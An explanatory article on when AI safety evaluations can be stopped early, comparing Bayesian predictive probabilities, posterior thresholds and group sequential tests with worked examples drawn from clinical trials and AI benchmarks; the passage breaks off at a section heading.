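# Stopping AI Safety Evaluations Early by Predicting the Final Verdict

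## Why an evaluation might be stopped early, and what can go wrong

A safety evaluation is a series of tests that measures how often an AI model does something harmful. In the simplest kind, an evaluator sends the model prompts that invite a dangerous answer, and a person or a second model scores each output as harmful or not. In red-teaming, testers use tricks to try to get around the model's safeguards. At the end, the evaluator counts the harmful outputs and decides whether the model is safe enough for release or for some narrower use.

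Before testing begins, the evaluator sets a planned maximum number of tests, written N, and a verdict rule. If nobody stops the evaluation early, all N tests run and the verdict rule turns their results into "pass" or "fail". The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, has both, but its rule assigns one of five grades instead of a pass or fail. Its official test gives a chatbot 12,000 private prompts in each language, and an ensemble of evaluator models judges every response. The top grade, "Excellent", requires that fewer than 0.1% of responses violate the standard, or fewer than 12 of the 12,000.

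Suppose the twelfth violation turns up at prompt 3,000. The model can no longer earn the top grade, whatever happens on the other 9,000 prompts, so a tester who cares only about that grade can stop. The decision is harder if the first 3,000 prompts produce only one violation, because the top grade is then likely but not certain. Some medical researchers handle this situation in clinical trials by monitoring the predictive probability, which is the chance that the finished study would reach a given verdict, given the results so far and averaged over what is still uncertain. For an AI model, it is the chance that the finished evaluation would return "pass". When that chance is close to 1 or 0, the remaining tests look like a waste of money, but it is disputed whether that is reason enough to stop a safety evaluation.

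### What the tests cost

Running an evaluation to the end can be expensive. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each, in which the model attempts every item five times because its answers can vary between runs. Testing one model this way takes a million calls. In agent tests, where a model uses software tools to complete a long job, the cost depends mainly on the length of each run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Optimal stopping* that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. According to Pilditch, the tokens for a single task in some agent benchmarks cost hundreds of US dollars.

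*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models on nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times would cost roughly $320,000. Repeats are hard to omit because performance on one customer-service benchmark can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when the measure is consistency over eight. According to the same article, AI safety institutes, academics and journalists who try to test frontier agents independently now reach the limit of their budgets before the limit of their methods. AISI notes that faster release cycles leave less time for testing, and a slow evaluation also leaves developers less time to fix what the testers find.

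An evaluator could save compute by cutting each test short instead of running fewer tests, but this works badly for agents. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved around 8% of a set of narrow hacking tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens. A tight cap would have made those models look less capable, and so less dangerous, than they were. Running fewer tests is therefore the better way to look for savings. In the IBM Research paper *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) complain that fixed-size benchmarks keep running after the outcome is statistically clear.

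### Looking before the end

Stopping an evaluation early requires an interim look, which is an analysis of the results so far, made while the evaluation is still running. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines "interim analysis" broadly in its *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), as any examination of data from a trial's subjects while the trial is going on. By that standard, an evaluator who glances at a running score has taken an interim look.

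To interpret an interim look, the evaluator needs two concepts from Bayesian statistics, the prior and the posterior. A prior describes how plausible each possible value of an unknown quantity is before the study, and a posterior describes how plausible each value is once the data are taken into account. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a notice of draft guidance, describes them as the pre-study and post-study positions. In a safety evaluation, the unknown quantity is the model's true harm rate, meaning the share of its outputs that would be harmful across the whole population of prompts from which the tests are drawn. A run of harmless outputs moves the posterior toward lower rates, and each harmful output moves it back up. At an interim look, the posterior is based on only part of the data.

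### Why repeated looks mislead

Most evaluators know the ordinary significance test better, and the harm from checking results early is best documented for this test. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model's harm rate is below some limit. The evaluator starts by assuming the opposite, that the rate is at or above the limit, and calculates the p-value, which is how often a model exactly at the limit would produce results at least as good as those observed. If the p-value is 5% or less, the evaluator rejects the assumption and clears the model. When the test is used only once, at the planned end, it wrongly clears a model at the limit at most about 5% of the time.

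Suppose the evaluator instead runs the same test after every hundred prompts and stops at the first favorable result. Because testing continues after an unlucky stretch, a model at the limit needs only one sufficiently lucky stretch to pass. The chance of error is now the chance that the p-value is at or below 5% at any of the checks, which must be larger than the chance that it is at or below 5% at the last one.

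*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) tabulates how often at least one test finds a difference between two treatments that are in fact equally good, when evenly spaced tests are each run at the 5% level. The middle column below gives these figures. The right-hand column gives the rate for k independent tests, 1 − 0.95^k.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive | The same, if every test used fresh data |
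|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | nearly 100% |

The rates climb more slowly than they would for separate tests because each look reuses all the earlier data, so a false alarm at one look tends to overlap with a false alarm at the next. With unlimited looks, though, a false positive becomes certain. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current reporting guideline for randomized trials, gives 19% for five looks, but in Pocock's table that is the figure for ten. Pocock counted errors in both directions, whereas a safety evaluator worries mainly about wrongly clearing a model. Repeated looks still raise the error rate when only one direction counts. In the FDA's example of a trial with one look at the halfway point and one final test, each at a one-sided level of 2.5%, the overall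 error rate exceeds 2.5%.

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) uses one simulated trial to show how stopping early can produce a false positive. Both groups of patients had the same 30% chance of success. About 40% of the way through, with 143 patients in each group, one group had 45 successes and the other had 29, giving a p-value of 0.042. With one patient fewer per group, the difference had not been significant. At the end of the trial, the gap was still 16 successes, but the groups were much larger and the p-value was 0.212.

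Peeking of this kind used to be routine in medicine. Pocock surveyed the organizers of 40 cancer trials, and 33 had analyzed their results while the trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a further question about stopping rules, 22 had none. The organizers typically looked every four to six months, but an AI evaluator can refresh a score after every prompt, so the lower rows of the table may be the relevant ones. Survey researchers are tempted to peek too. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with no real effect, checking ordinary p-values every 10 respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th "severely inflates" the rate of false positives. Arviv and colleagues warn that peeking at a model evaluation and acting on the results invalidates the usual reading of both p-values and confidence intervals.

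Pocock's remedy was to set a stricter threshold at each look. With ten looks planned in advance, a threshold of about 1% at each one brings the overall error back to 5%. A rule that stops on the predictive probability tests something other than significance at each look, but the FDA does not assume that this avoids the problem. It treats the predictive probability as one of several scales on which a trial's stopping rule may be written, and holds that the choice of scale matters little as long as someone has worked out how often the whole design reaches wrong conclusions.

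### Early pass, early fail and the two errors

Trials that stop early because of their results usually do so for efficacy or futility. A trial stops for efficacy when its results already show that the treatment works. Ciolino and colleagues cite a Brazilian trial of clot removal after stroke that planned for 690 patients and stopped based on the results of the first 174. A trial stops for futility when it is unlikely to show anything even if it runs to the end. They cite a trial of intensive glucose control after stroke that stopped after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients, which saved less than a fifth of the enrollment. Outcomes were favorable in 20.5% of one group and 21.6% of the other.

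If an evaluation aims to show that a model is acceptably safe, "the treatment works" becomes "the model is safe enough". An efficacy stop is then an early pass, made because a pass is nearly certain, and a futility stop is an early fail, made because a pass has become very unlikely. "Pass" and "fail" are clearer than the trial terms, whose meanings swap when the aim is reversed. If an evaluator sets out to show that a model *can* help build a weapon, an efficacy stop is an early fail. AI researchers have also not settled on how to use these terms. Arviv and colleagues reserve "efficacy" for comparisons between two models, and use "threshold crossing" when a single model's score is confidently above or below a limit. Trials also have safety stops, which protect enrolled patients. Safety evaluations don't need them, because they test models on prompts, and harm is the outcome they measure.

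Either kind of stop can produce a mistake. A false pass is passing a model whose true harm rate is unacceptable, and a false fail is failing one whose true rate is acceptable. Nobody observes the true rate, so even a full run of N tests can end in a false pass if an unsafe model happens to give unusually few harmful responses. An early stop can therefore go wrong by giving a different verdict from the one the full evaluation would have given, or by giving the same verdict when that verdict is wrong about the model. The predictive probability measures only the risk of a different verdict.

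The two stops also have opposite effects on errors. Ciolino and colleagues point out that, contrary to a common belief, a futility look by itself does not raise a trial's false-positive rate, though it can reduce the trial's power to detect a real effect. By the same reasoning, a look that can only fail a model early adds no false passes to a safety evaluation, because it only removes chances to pass. It can add false fails, when an acceptable model starts badly and the evaluation stops before its results improve. A look that can only pass a model early can add false passes but not false fails.

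### The running example

As an example for the later arguments, suppose an evaluator has N = 100 prompts, made from ten templates with ten variants each. A template is one underlying attack or scenario from which an evaluator makes several test items. Real suites also use templates, on a larger scale. MLCommons made all 43,090 items in an early version of its benchmark from templates (*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*). In the example, the verdict is "pass" if at most 5 of the 100 outputs are harmful. This rule limits the number of harmful outputs in the sample. What true harm rate would be unacceptable is a separate decision.

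The prior is uniform, so before the first prompt every harm rate from 0 to 100% is treated as equally plausible. This keeps the arithmetic simple and doesn't favor the model in advance, though hardly anyone believes it of a current chatbot, since it puts half the probability on harm rates above 50%.

The evaluator takes one interim look, after 50 prompts, and computes the predictive probability of a pass. If it is 0.95 or more, the evaluation stops with an early pass. If it is 0.05 or less, the evaluation stops with an early fail. Otherwise, the evaluator runs the other 50 prompts and applies the verdict rule. This procedure doesn't specify which 50 prompts come first. They could be five variants of every template, or all ten variants of only five templates. Because a model tends to get similar results on variants of the same template, these two selections provide quite different evidence.

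## The case for stopping once the final verdict can be predicted

Suppose for now that the 100 prompts in the running example are independent, so it doesn't matter which 50 come first. (Shared templates would change the figures below.) Before testing began, the evaluator fixed a verdict rule and committed to acting on the verdict. The remaining prompts therefore matter only if they could still change the verdict. If they almost certainly could not, running them would take time and money without affecting the decision.

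The argument for stopping is clearest when the remaining results cannot change the verdict, as when a chatbot reaches its twelfth violation with 9,000 prompts left. Advocates of the predictive probability would also stop when the verdict is nearly certain, which statisticians call stochastic curtailment. In medicine they had an ethical reason as well as a financial one, because patients in a hopeless trial keep receiving an inferior treatment.

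In 1982 Halperin and colleagues proposed that trial organizers calculate conditional power, the chance of a significant final result given the data so far and one of the two hypotheses written down at the start. Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Blackburn (1986), in *Monitoring clinical trials*, argued that organizers should average this chance over their current beliefs about the treatment, because both starting hypotheses may be implausible by the interim look. Herson had already used such averages, called predictive probabilities, to design small cancer trials in 1979. Lee and Liu (2008), in *A predictive probability design for phase II cancer clinical trials*, wrote that his cut-offs were somewhat arbitrary and did not guarantee any error rate. They set out to fix this.

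Saville, Connor and colleagues (2014) argue in *The utility of Bayesian predictive probabilities for interim monitoring of clinical trials* that when an interim look is meant to predict a trial's outcome, only predictive probabilities properly account for the amount of data still to come. Interim evidence can be weak but likely to become convincing by the end, or look fairly good even though the trial has no realistic chance of success.

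### Lee and Liu's procedure

Lee and Liu designed their procedure for phase II cancer trials, small early studies in which every patient receives the new drug and either responds or does not. The same procedure can be used for a safety evaluation if it counts harmful outputs instead of patient responses, and if a model passes by having few of them rather than many.

1. Choose a prior for the harm rate from the beta family, written Beta(a, b). The numbers a and b act like counts of harmful and harmless outputs from earlier experience, and a larger total means a firmer opinion. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1).
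2. After n tests with x harmful outputs, add the counts to the prior. The posterior is Beta(a + x, b + n − x).
3. Let m = N − n be the number of tests left, and work out the probability of every possible number y of harmful outputs among them. This is the beta-binomial distribution: Pr(y) = C(m, y) × B(a + x + y, b + N − x − y) / B(a + x, b + n − x). C(m, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from m, and B is the beta function, which any statistics package can compute.
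4. For each y, apply the verdict rule to the completed evaluation, with its x + y harmful outputs. Record 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
5. Add up the probabilities of the futures that pass. The total is the predictive probability.
6. Compare the total with a lower threshold θL and an upper threshold θU. Below θL, stop and fail. Above θU, stop and pass. Otherwise continue.

The beta-binomial distribution in step 3 is wider than the ordinary binomial because it accounts for the evaluator's uncertainty about the harm rate as well as chance variation in the remaining outputs.

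Lee and Liu illustrate the steps with a trial of at most 40 patients in which 16 of the first 23 have responded. The investigators will call the drug promising at the end if the posterior probability that its response rate exceeds 60% is above 0.90. With a prior of Beta(0.6, 0.4), that requires at least 12 responses from the remaining 17 patients. The probabilities of 12 through 17 responses add up to 0.5656, so the drug has only a little better than an even chance of being called promising, even though almost 70% of patients have responded so far.

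When one of the first 50 outputs in the running example is harmful, the posterior is Beta(2, 50). The model then passes if the other 50 prompts produce at most four more harmful outputs. The chance of zero more is (50 × 51)/(100 × 101), or 0.2525. The chances of exactly one, two, three and four more are 0.2550, 0.1913, 0.1262 and 0.0772. Adding all five gives a 0.902 chance of passing. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

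| Harmful outputs in the first 50 | Further harmful outputs a pass allows | Predictive probability of passing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.987 | Early pass |
| 1 | 4 | 0.902 | Continue |
| 2 | 3 | 0.671 | Continue |
| 3 | 2 | 0.348 | Continue |
| 4 | 1 | 0.107 | Continue |
| 5 | 0 | 0.014 | Early fail |
| 6 or more | None | 0 | Early fail |

A model can pass early only if it produces no harmful outputs in the first half of the evaluation. A model with five harmful outputs has not yet exceeded the limit, but to pass it would have to answer another 50 prompts without producing another.

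The sum in step 5 counts a bare pass the same as a comfortable one. Djeridi, Ghouar and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of the prediction of satisfaction design*, propose weighting each successful ending by one minus its p-value, so that futures with stronger results count for more. That suits an investigator who cares how convincing the success is, but an evaluator with a binary verdict rule has already decided to treat all passes alike.

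### How much the prior matters

The table's values depend on the uniform prior. Suppose the evaluator had instead started with Beta(1, 19), which has an average harm rate of 5% and is equivalent to the uniform prior plus 18 harmless outputs. One harmful output in the first 50 would then give a predictive probability of 0.953 instead of 0.902, and the model would pass early.

Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994), in *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials*, reanalyzed a bowel cancer trial and calculated the chance that the comparison with the control group would still be inconclusive after another 188 deaths. The chance was 9% when they used the data alone, 26% when they used a skeptical prior for the prediction, and 41% when they also used that prior in the final analysis.

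An evaluator can use one prior to predict how a run will end and a different standard to judge the result. In a lecture, Saville (2015) recommends predicting with an "honest" prior that draws on past data, but judging each simulated ending with a flat or skeptical prior. The running example separates prediction from judgment further, because its verdict rule only counts harmful outputs. The prior can therefore affect whether a run finishes, but not the verdict of a finished run.

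Another safeguard is to repeat the prediction under several priors. The protocol *Pragmatic, randomized, blinded trial to shorten pharmacologic treatment of newborns* sets out a halfway analysis that uses neutral, skeptical and enthusiastic priors in turn to predict whether the final p-value will be 0.05 or less. An evaluator could similarly allow an early pass only when the probability of passing is high even under the skeptical prior. In the running example, the uniform prior would fill that role because it is the more pessimistic of the two considered here, and one harmful output in 50 would not be enough for an early pass.

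### Predictive probability and conditional power

Conditional power is the chance of a pass if the harm rate has one assumed value. As Micoli, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation‐Based Bayesian Predictive Probability of Success for Interim Monitoring of Clinical Trials*, set out formally, the predictive probability is the average of this quantity over the posterior. Writing h for the harm rate and f for its posterior density:

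predictive probability = ∫ Pr(pass | h, data) f(h | data) dh

Using only the harm rate observed so far, instead of averaging over possible rates, can give a badly wrong prediction when harmful outputs are rare, because it uses an uncertain estimate as if it were the true rate. After 50 harmless outputs, the observed rate is zero and the conditional power is exactly 1. If one of the 50 outputs is harmful, the observed rate is 2% and the conditional power is 0.997. An evaluator using the same 0.95 threshold would then pass the model, although the predictive probability is only 0.902.

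Under a pessimistic assumption that the true harm rate is 10%, a model with no harmful outputs in the first half would have only a 62% chance of passing the full evaluation. The 0.987 in the table is much higher because, after 50 harmless outputs, the posterior gives little weight to harm rates of 10% or more.

For large evaluations in which harmful outputs are not too rare, a normal approximation can replace the sum. Let z be the number of standard errors by which the observed harm rate is below the limit at the interim look, r the fraction of the planned data seen by then, and c the value z must reach at the end for a pass. Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. With a flat prior, the formulas are as follows. The last column shows their values for a look at the halfway point with z = 1 and c = 1.645, the critical value of a one-sided 5% test.

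| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive probability | Φ((z − √r·c)/√(1−r)) | 0.41 |
| Conditional power, current trend | Φ((z/√r − c)/√(1−r)) | 0.37 |
| Conditional power, null hypothesis | Φ((√r·z − c)/√(1−r)) | 0.09 |

The null hypothesis is that the model is exactly at the limit. Its good results so far would then be luck, and the remaining tests would on average add nothing to them. The current-trend assumption is that the remaining tests will go as well as the earlier ones.

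The expression inside Φ for the predictive probability is √r times the expression for the current trend, so the predictive probability is always closer to one half. At the halfway look, the two barely differ when z = 1, but when z = 2 the current trend gives 0.95 and the predictive probability is 0.88, a difference that could decide whether testing stops. The difference shrinks as r approaches 1, because the evaluator has little left to learn about the rate.

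### Why not simply monitor the posterior?

A Bayesian alternative is to stop when the posterior alone is convincing, for example when there is a 95% probability that the harm rate is below some limit. Saville shows what this rule leaves out, using an imaginary trial of 100 patients with a uniform prior. The trial succeeds if the final posterior probability that the response rate exceeds 50% is above 0.95, which requires at least 59 responses. The table shows one course the trial might take.

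| Responses so far | Posterior probability that the rate exceeds 50% | Conditional power at the hoped-for 65% | Conditional power at the observed rate | Predictive probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 28 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 41 of 75 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.060 | 0.086 |
| 49 of 90 | 0.80 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The posterior probability stays near 0.81 between 20 and 90 patients. That value is encouraging at 20 patients, but at 90 the trial is about to fail, because all ten remaining patients would have to respond for it to succeed. A single posterior threshold cannot distinguish these two cases.

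Sambucini (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Monitoring of Single-Arm Trials*, compares three rules for stopping unpromising trials. Thall and Simon's rule stops a trial when the posterior probability that the drug works falls below a fixed threshold. BOP2 also uses the posterior probability, but its threshold rises as patients accumulate. The third is Lee and Liu's predictive rule. Sambucini modified BOP2 and Lee and Liu's rule slightly to allow for uncertainty about the standard treatment, and tuned all three rules so that a drug with a 40% response rate would succeed at most 10% of the time. The figures below are for trials of up to 40 patients, with a look after every patient from the tenth onward.

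| Rule | Stop after 10 patients if responses are at most | Needed to succeed after 40 | Chance of success if the true rate is 60% | Average patients if the true rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed posterior threshold | 4 | 19 | 76% | 16.0 |
| Rising posterior threshold | 2 | 20 | 86% | 20.6 |
| Predictive probability | 1 | 21 | 86% | 25.6 |

The predictive rule is lenient early in a trial, when poor results may still be bad luck, and stricter later. It therefore rejects fewer good drugs than the fixed threshold, but it needs almost ten more patients on average to stop the trial of a poor one. A safety evaluator using this rule would wrongly fail fewer models but take longer to fail the ones that should fail.

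BOP2 finds good drugs just as often without predicting anything. The benefit therefore comes from adjusting for the amount of data still to come, which a posterior threshold can also do if it rises as the trial goes on. This undercuts the claim by Saville and colleagues that only predictive probabilities account properly for the remaining data. Saville's own lecture contains a similar result. In the imaginary trial above, stopping when the predictive probability is below 0.20 is exactly equivalent to stopping when the posterior probability is below 0.577 at 20 patients, 0.799 at 50 and 0.897 at 75. The remaining advantages of predictive probabilities are mostly practical. A committee can understand a 20% chance of success more easily than a series of changing posterior cut-offs, and in complicated designs the equivalent cut-offs are hard to work out.

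Spiegelhalter and Freedman, two of the pioneers, argued in a 1994 paper with Parmar that the decision to stop should rest on the posterior. They called predictions "of secondary importance" because they put too much weight on reaching significance. A scientist cares more about whether the drug works than about whether one trial reaches significance. The objection has less force against an evaluator who must issue a pass or a fail under a published rule, but it still has some, because predicting the verdict is not the same as judging the model.

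In the running example, after one harmful output in 50, the posterior probability that the model's harm rate is below 10% is 0.969. A model that barely passes the full evaluation, with five harmful outputs in 100, ends with a probability of 0.946. The evidence at the halfway look is already stronger than a bare pass would provide, but under the predictive rule the evaluator continues, because the second half could still produce enough harmful outputs for the model to fail.

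Saville concludes from cases like this that when the predictive probability of success is above 0.95, the data in hand have usually met the final standard already, so an investigator who wants to stop for success can look at the posterior directly. Prediction becomes useful for this purpose when results arrive late, as when patients have enrolled but their two-year outcomes are unknown. Safety evaluations rarely have such delays because an automated grader scores a chatbot's outputs within moments, although human experts sometimes take weeks to grade the answers. Prediction is therefore more useful for stopping early with a fail than with a pass.

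Lee and Liu also leave out the early pass by setting θU to 1.0, so their trials never stop early for success. They do this because giving more patients a drug that works benefits those patients and makes the estimate more precise. An AI evaluation has no patients to benefit, but the gain in precision applies to it as much as to a drug trial.

### Setting the thresholds by simulation

A predictive threshold limits only the risk of contradicting the full run, so trial designers adjust θL, θU and the final standard until the whole procedure has acceptable error rates. Lee (2024), in *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*, notes that regulators often recommend such calibration. The designer picks a true rate at which the treatment should fail, simulates 10,000 or 100,000 complete trials at that rate, and counts how many wrongly succeed. The designer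 then runs a second set of simulations at a rate where the treatment should succeed, and counts how many wrongly fail.

Lee and Liu apply this to a lung cancer trial. The standard treatment had a response rate of 20%, the investigators hoped for 40%, and both error rates had to be at most 10%. Lee and Liu searched over sample sizes and thresholds and chose a maximum of 36 patients and a θL of 0.001. If a drug is no better than the standard treatment, the resulting design has an 8.8% chance of accepting it and an 86% chance of stopping early. A conventional two-stage design with the same maximum size has only a 46% chance of stopping early for such a drug.

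That advantage is smaller than it looks. When the new drug is no better than the standard, Lee and Liu's design uses 27.7 patients on average, compared with 28.3 for the two-stage design. The new drug needs 11 responses to succeed, and the last three stopping points are 7 responses in 33 patients, 8 in 34 and 9 in 35, when it can no longer reach 11. Stopping at one of these points counts as early termination but saves only one to three patients.

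The design tolerates changes to the schedule. When Lee and Liu simulated looking at the data after every five or ten patients instead of after each one, the false-positive rate stayed at 8.8%. *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* adds that the same predictive threshold can be used at every look, because the prediction already accounts for the data still to be collected.

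Simulation can require a lot of computation when the predictive probability has no simple formula. Saville gives the example of a design with three looks, each needing 1,000 simulated completions. Testing this design on 1,000 simulated trials takes 3 million completed data sets for each assumed true rate. The running example needs no simulation, because with independent prompts and a single look the evaluator can calculate everything exactly.

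| True harm rate | Chance of stopping at the look | Average prompts run | Chance of passing if all 100 run | Chance of passing with the look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 37% | 82 | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| 5% | 18% | 91 | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| 10% | 57% | 71 | 5.8% | 5.9% |

These figures strongly support the method. One look saves between 9% and 29% of the prompts and changes the chance of passing by at most about 0.2 percentage points. The savings are smallest for the model at the 5% limit, because its verdict stays in doubt longest. More looks would save more prompts but also give unsafe models more chances to pass early by luck, so critics ask for a guarantee that holds for any number of looks.

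Calibration limits wrong verdicts, but the estimate is still biased. In Lee and Liu's simulations of the lung cancer design, drugs with a true response rate of 20% had an average observed rate of 17%, because trials that started badly stopped before they could recover. In a safety evaluation, an early fail would tend to overstate the harm rate, and an early pass would tend to understate it. In the running example, an early pass always has an observed harm rate of zero.

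### Where people have used it

Medical researchers have used predictive probabilities to end enrollment in large trials. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) describes the cancer trial CALGB 49907, which stopped enrolling at 633 patients out of a possible 1,800.

Micoli and colleagues report a closer decision, from a trial of treatments for severe COVID-19. At one review, 58 patients had received the drug cyclosporine and 75 were in the control group. The posterior probability that cyclosporine sped up recovery was 0.44, far below the required 0.975, but up to 67 more patients could still join that arm. The monitoring committee asked how likely the drug was to meet the requirement once they had joined. Statisticians simulated the rest of the trial 2,500 times, and the drug met it in 6.1% of the runs. The committee recommended that no more patients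 receive cyclosporine. The protocol had not provided for this analysis, so the committee used the prediction only as advice.

Technology companies face a problem more like the AI evaluator's, since they run many cheap experiments and can check the results every day. In *Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation*, Zaidi, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 345 experiments at Meta, which they believed was its first use in this field. For each experiment, they compared what a stopping rule would have recommended on day 7 with the actual result on day 14. The predictive rule recommended launching a product change if the probability of success was above 0.9 and abandoning it if the probability was below 0.1. They also tested an always-valid p-value, which allows for repeated looks, and a rule of thumb based on the lower end of a 90% uncertainty interval.

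| Rule | Failures correctly abandoned | Launches recommended | Launches not supported on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive probability | 156 | 26 | 8 (31%) |
| Always-valid p-value | 185 | 32 | 17 (53%) |
| Rule of thumb | 170 | 78 | 50 (64%) |

The predictive rule led to the fewest bad launches but also caught the fewest failures. The comparison favors this rule because success meant agreeing with the day-14 result, which is what a predictive probability estimates. An always-valid p-value instead controls errors about the true effect, and the true effects were unknown, so the comparison couldn't measure those errors.

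The 8 unsupported launches are also more than the predictions implied. Every recommended launch had a predicted chance of success above 0.9, so on average fewer than 3 of the 26 should have fallen short. Zaidi and colleagues do not explain the gap. One possible cause is their flat prior, which treats large effects as no less plausible than small ones. If most product changes do very little, many of the experiments that look best on day 7 will look good by chance, and their measured effects will shrink in the second week. Zaidi and colleagues suggest more informative priors as future work. AI evaluators should take this problem seriously, since a stated probability of 0.95 can be too high if the model behind it is wrong.

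As of early December 2026, no published safety evaluation of an AI model appears to have used the predictive probability of the final verdict to decide when to stop. The closest published method for stopping a whole evaluation is Pilditch's Bayesian optimal stopping. Several other groups predict how a single agent run will end so that they can cut it short. *EarlyEval* (2026) uses two classifiers trained on past runs. One estimates from the steps so far whether the agent will succeed, the other estimates whether it will fail, and the run ends when either is confident enough. *StopLoss* (2026) uses a small language model to score a run for signs of failure at regular checkpoints. Its developers set the threshold for stopping so that it would have cut off no more than a chosen fraction of the successful runs in a calibration set.

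Like Lee and Liu's procedure, these tools predict the ending and use two thresholds, but they save steps within a test rather than whole tests. Their mistakes also enter the data. If a tool stops a run and records it as harmless just before the agent would have done something dangerous, the final count is wrong, and no later calculation can correct it. Such mistakes are not rare. *Divergent Paths* (2026) stopped agent runs when a predictor was at least 90% confident of the outcome. On one benchmark, this ended 45% of the runs early and saved 20% of the generation steps, but only 84% of the predictions were right.

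## The case for error guarantees that survive repeated looks

The people who rely on a safety verdict usually had no part in the testing and may not share the evaluator's prior. Critics of the predictive probability therefore want the chance that a model with an unacceptable true harm rate passes to stay below a stated limit, whatever anyone believed beforehand and however often the evaluator looked at the results. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on cheaper model evaluation, likewise concludes that reliable early stopping "requires a valid sequential rule".

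In significance-test terms, the null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, and a false pass is a false positive. Suppose that in the running example a harm rate of 10% or more is unacceptable and the 100 prompts are independent. A model with a harm rate of exactly 10% produces five or fewer harmful outputs, and so passes, with probability 0.0576. Models with higher rates pass less often, so 0.0576 is the highest false-pass rate of the full evaluation.

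### What early passes add

An evaluator might look at the results once, after 50 prompts, and pass the model early if no output was harmful. A model whose outputs are harmful 10% of the time would pass early with probability 0.0052. In 62% of those cases, it would have passed the full evaluation anyway. The other 38% are new false passes, which raise its false-pass rate from 0.0576 to 0.0596.

Failing models early can only lower the rate at which unsafe models pass. The rule that fails a model with five harmful outputs in its first 50 lowers that rate to 0.0586, because it stops a few unsafe models that would otherwise have passed.

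One look therefore raises the error rate very little, but frequent looks raise it more. Suppose the evaluator recalculates the predictive probability after every prompt and stops only for early passes. With the uniform prior, the probability reaches 0.95 after 38 harmless outputs in a row. With one harmful output it reaches 0.95 at prompt 57, with two at prompt 72, with three at 84 and with four at 94. A model that produces harmful outputs 10% of the time passes at one of these points, or finishes with exactly five harmful outputs, in 7.9% of evaluations. That is more than a third above the rate for the full run, and the predictive probability does not reflect this increase.

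### Fixing the looks in advance

Pocock's remedy, a stricter threshold at each look, belongs to a family of methods called group sequential testing. If the evaluator in the running example requires a p-value of 3% or less at both prompt 50 and prompt 100, a model with no harmful outputs in the first half still passes early, since its p-value is 0.5%. The maximum number of harmful outputs allowed at prompt 100 drops from five to four. The false-pass rate under this rule is 2.7%, but borderline models pass less often. A model with a true harm rate of 5% passes 44% of the time instead of 62%.

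Pocock's method requires the evaluator to fix the number of looks beforehand. *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) relaxed this requirement. The designer instead chooses a function that sets how much of the permitted error may be used up by each point in the study. The threshold at any look then depends only on that function and the timing of the looks so far.

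Arviv and colleagues brought group sequential testing to AI benchmarks. Their procedure runs the items in batches. After each batch it divides the difference between two models' scores by its standard error, and compares the result with a critical value adjusted for the planned number of looks. On top of this they offer six reasons to stop:

- a significant difference between two models
- a difference too small to matter
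- a sufficiently precise score
- a score confidently above or below a limit
- a meaningful difference that has become unlikely (futility)
- too little gain in precision from further items

They tried the rules on stored results for 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The trial closest to a pass-or-fail evaluation discarded models that scored below 60 points and stopped testing the others once their scores were known to within two points. It used 30% of the items, compared with 50% without the 60-point rule, and it discarded 86 models early. In another trial, a new model had to beat an old one by at least two points, and testing also stopped when such an improvement looked unlikely. This trial used 63% of the items on average.

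The savings depended on how close the two models' scores were. Among 1,000 pairs of strong models, the procedure usually saved at least 60% of the work when the scores differed by more than two points. Pairs closer than 1.2 points typically needed the whole benchmark. The sequential procedure separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 items, but it could use far more than 1,200 items on the hard pairs.

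These results only partly carry over to safety testing. The method assumes independent observations, a roughly normal test statistic and a number of looks set in advance. Prompts made from shared templates violate the first assumption. Rare harms make the second doubtful, because at a harm rate of 0.1%, about nine in ten batches of 100 outputs contain no harmful output. Arviv and colleagues also give no formula for futility, which means stopping early with a fail. An evaluator could use a predictive probability for this and Pocock's thresholds for early passes. This would not weaken the guarantee, because early fails cannot add false passes.

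### Betting against the claim that the model is unsafe

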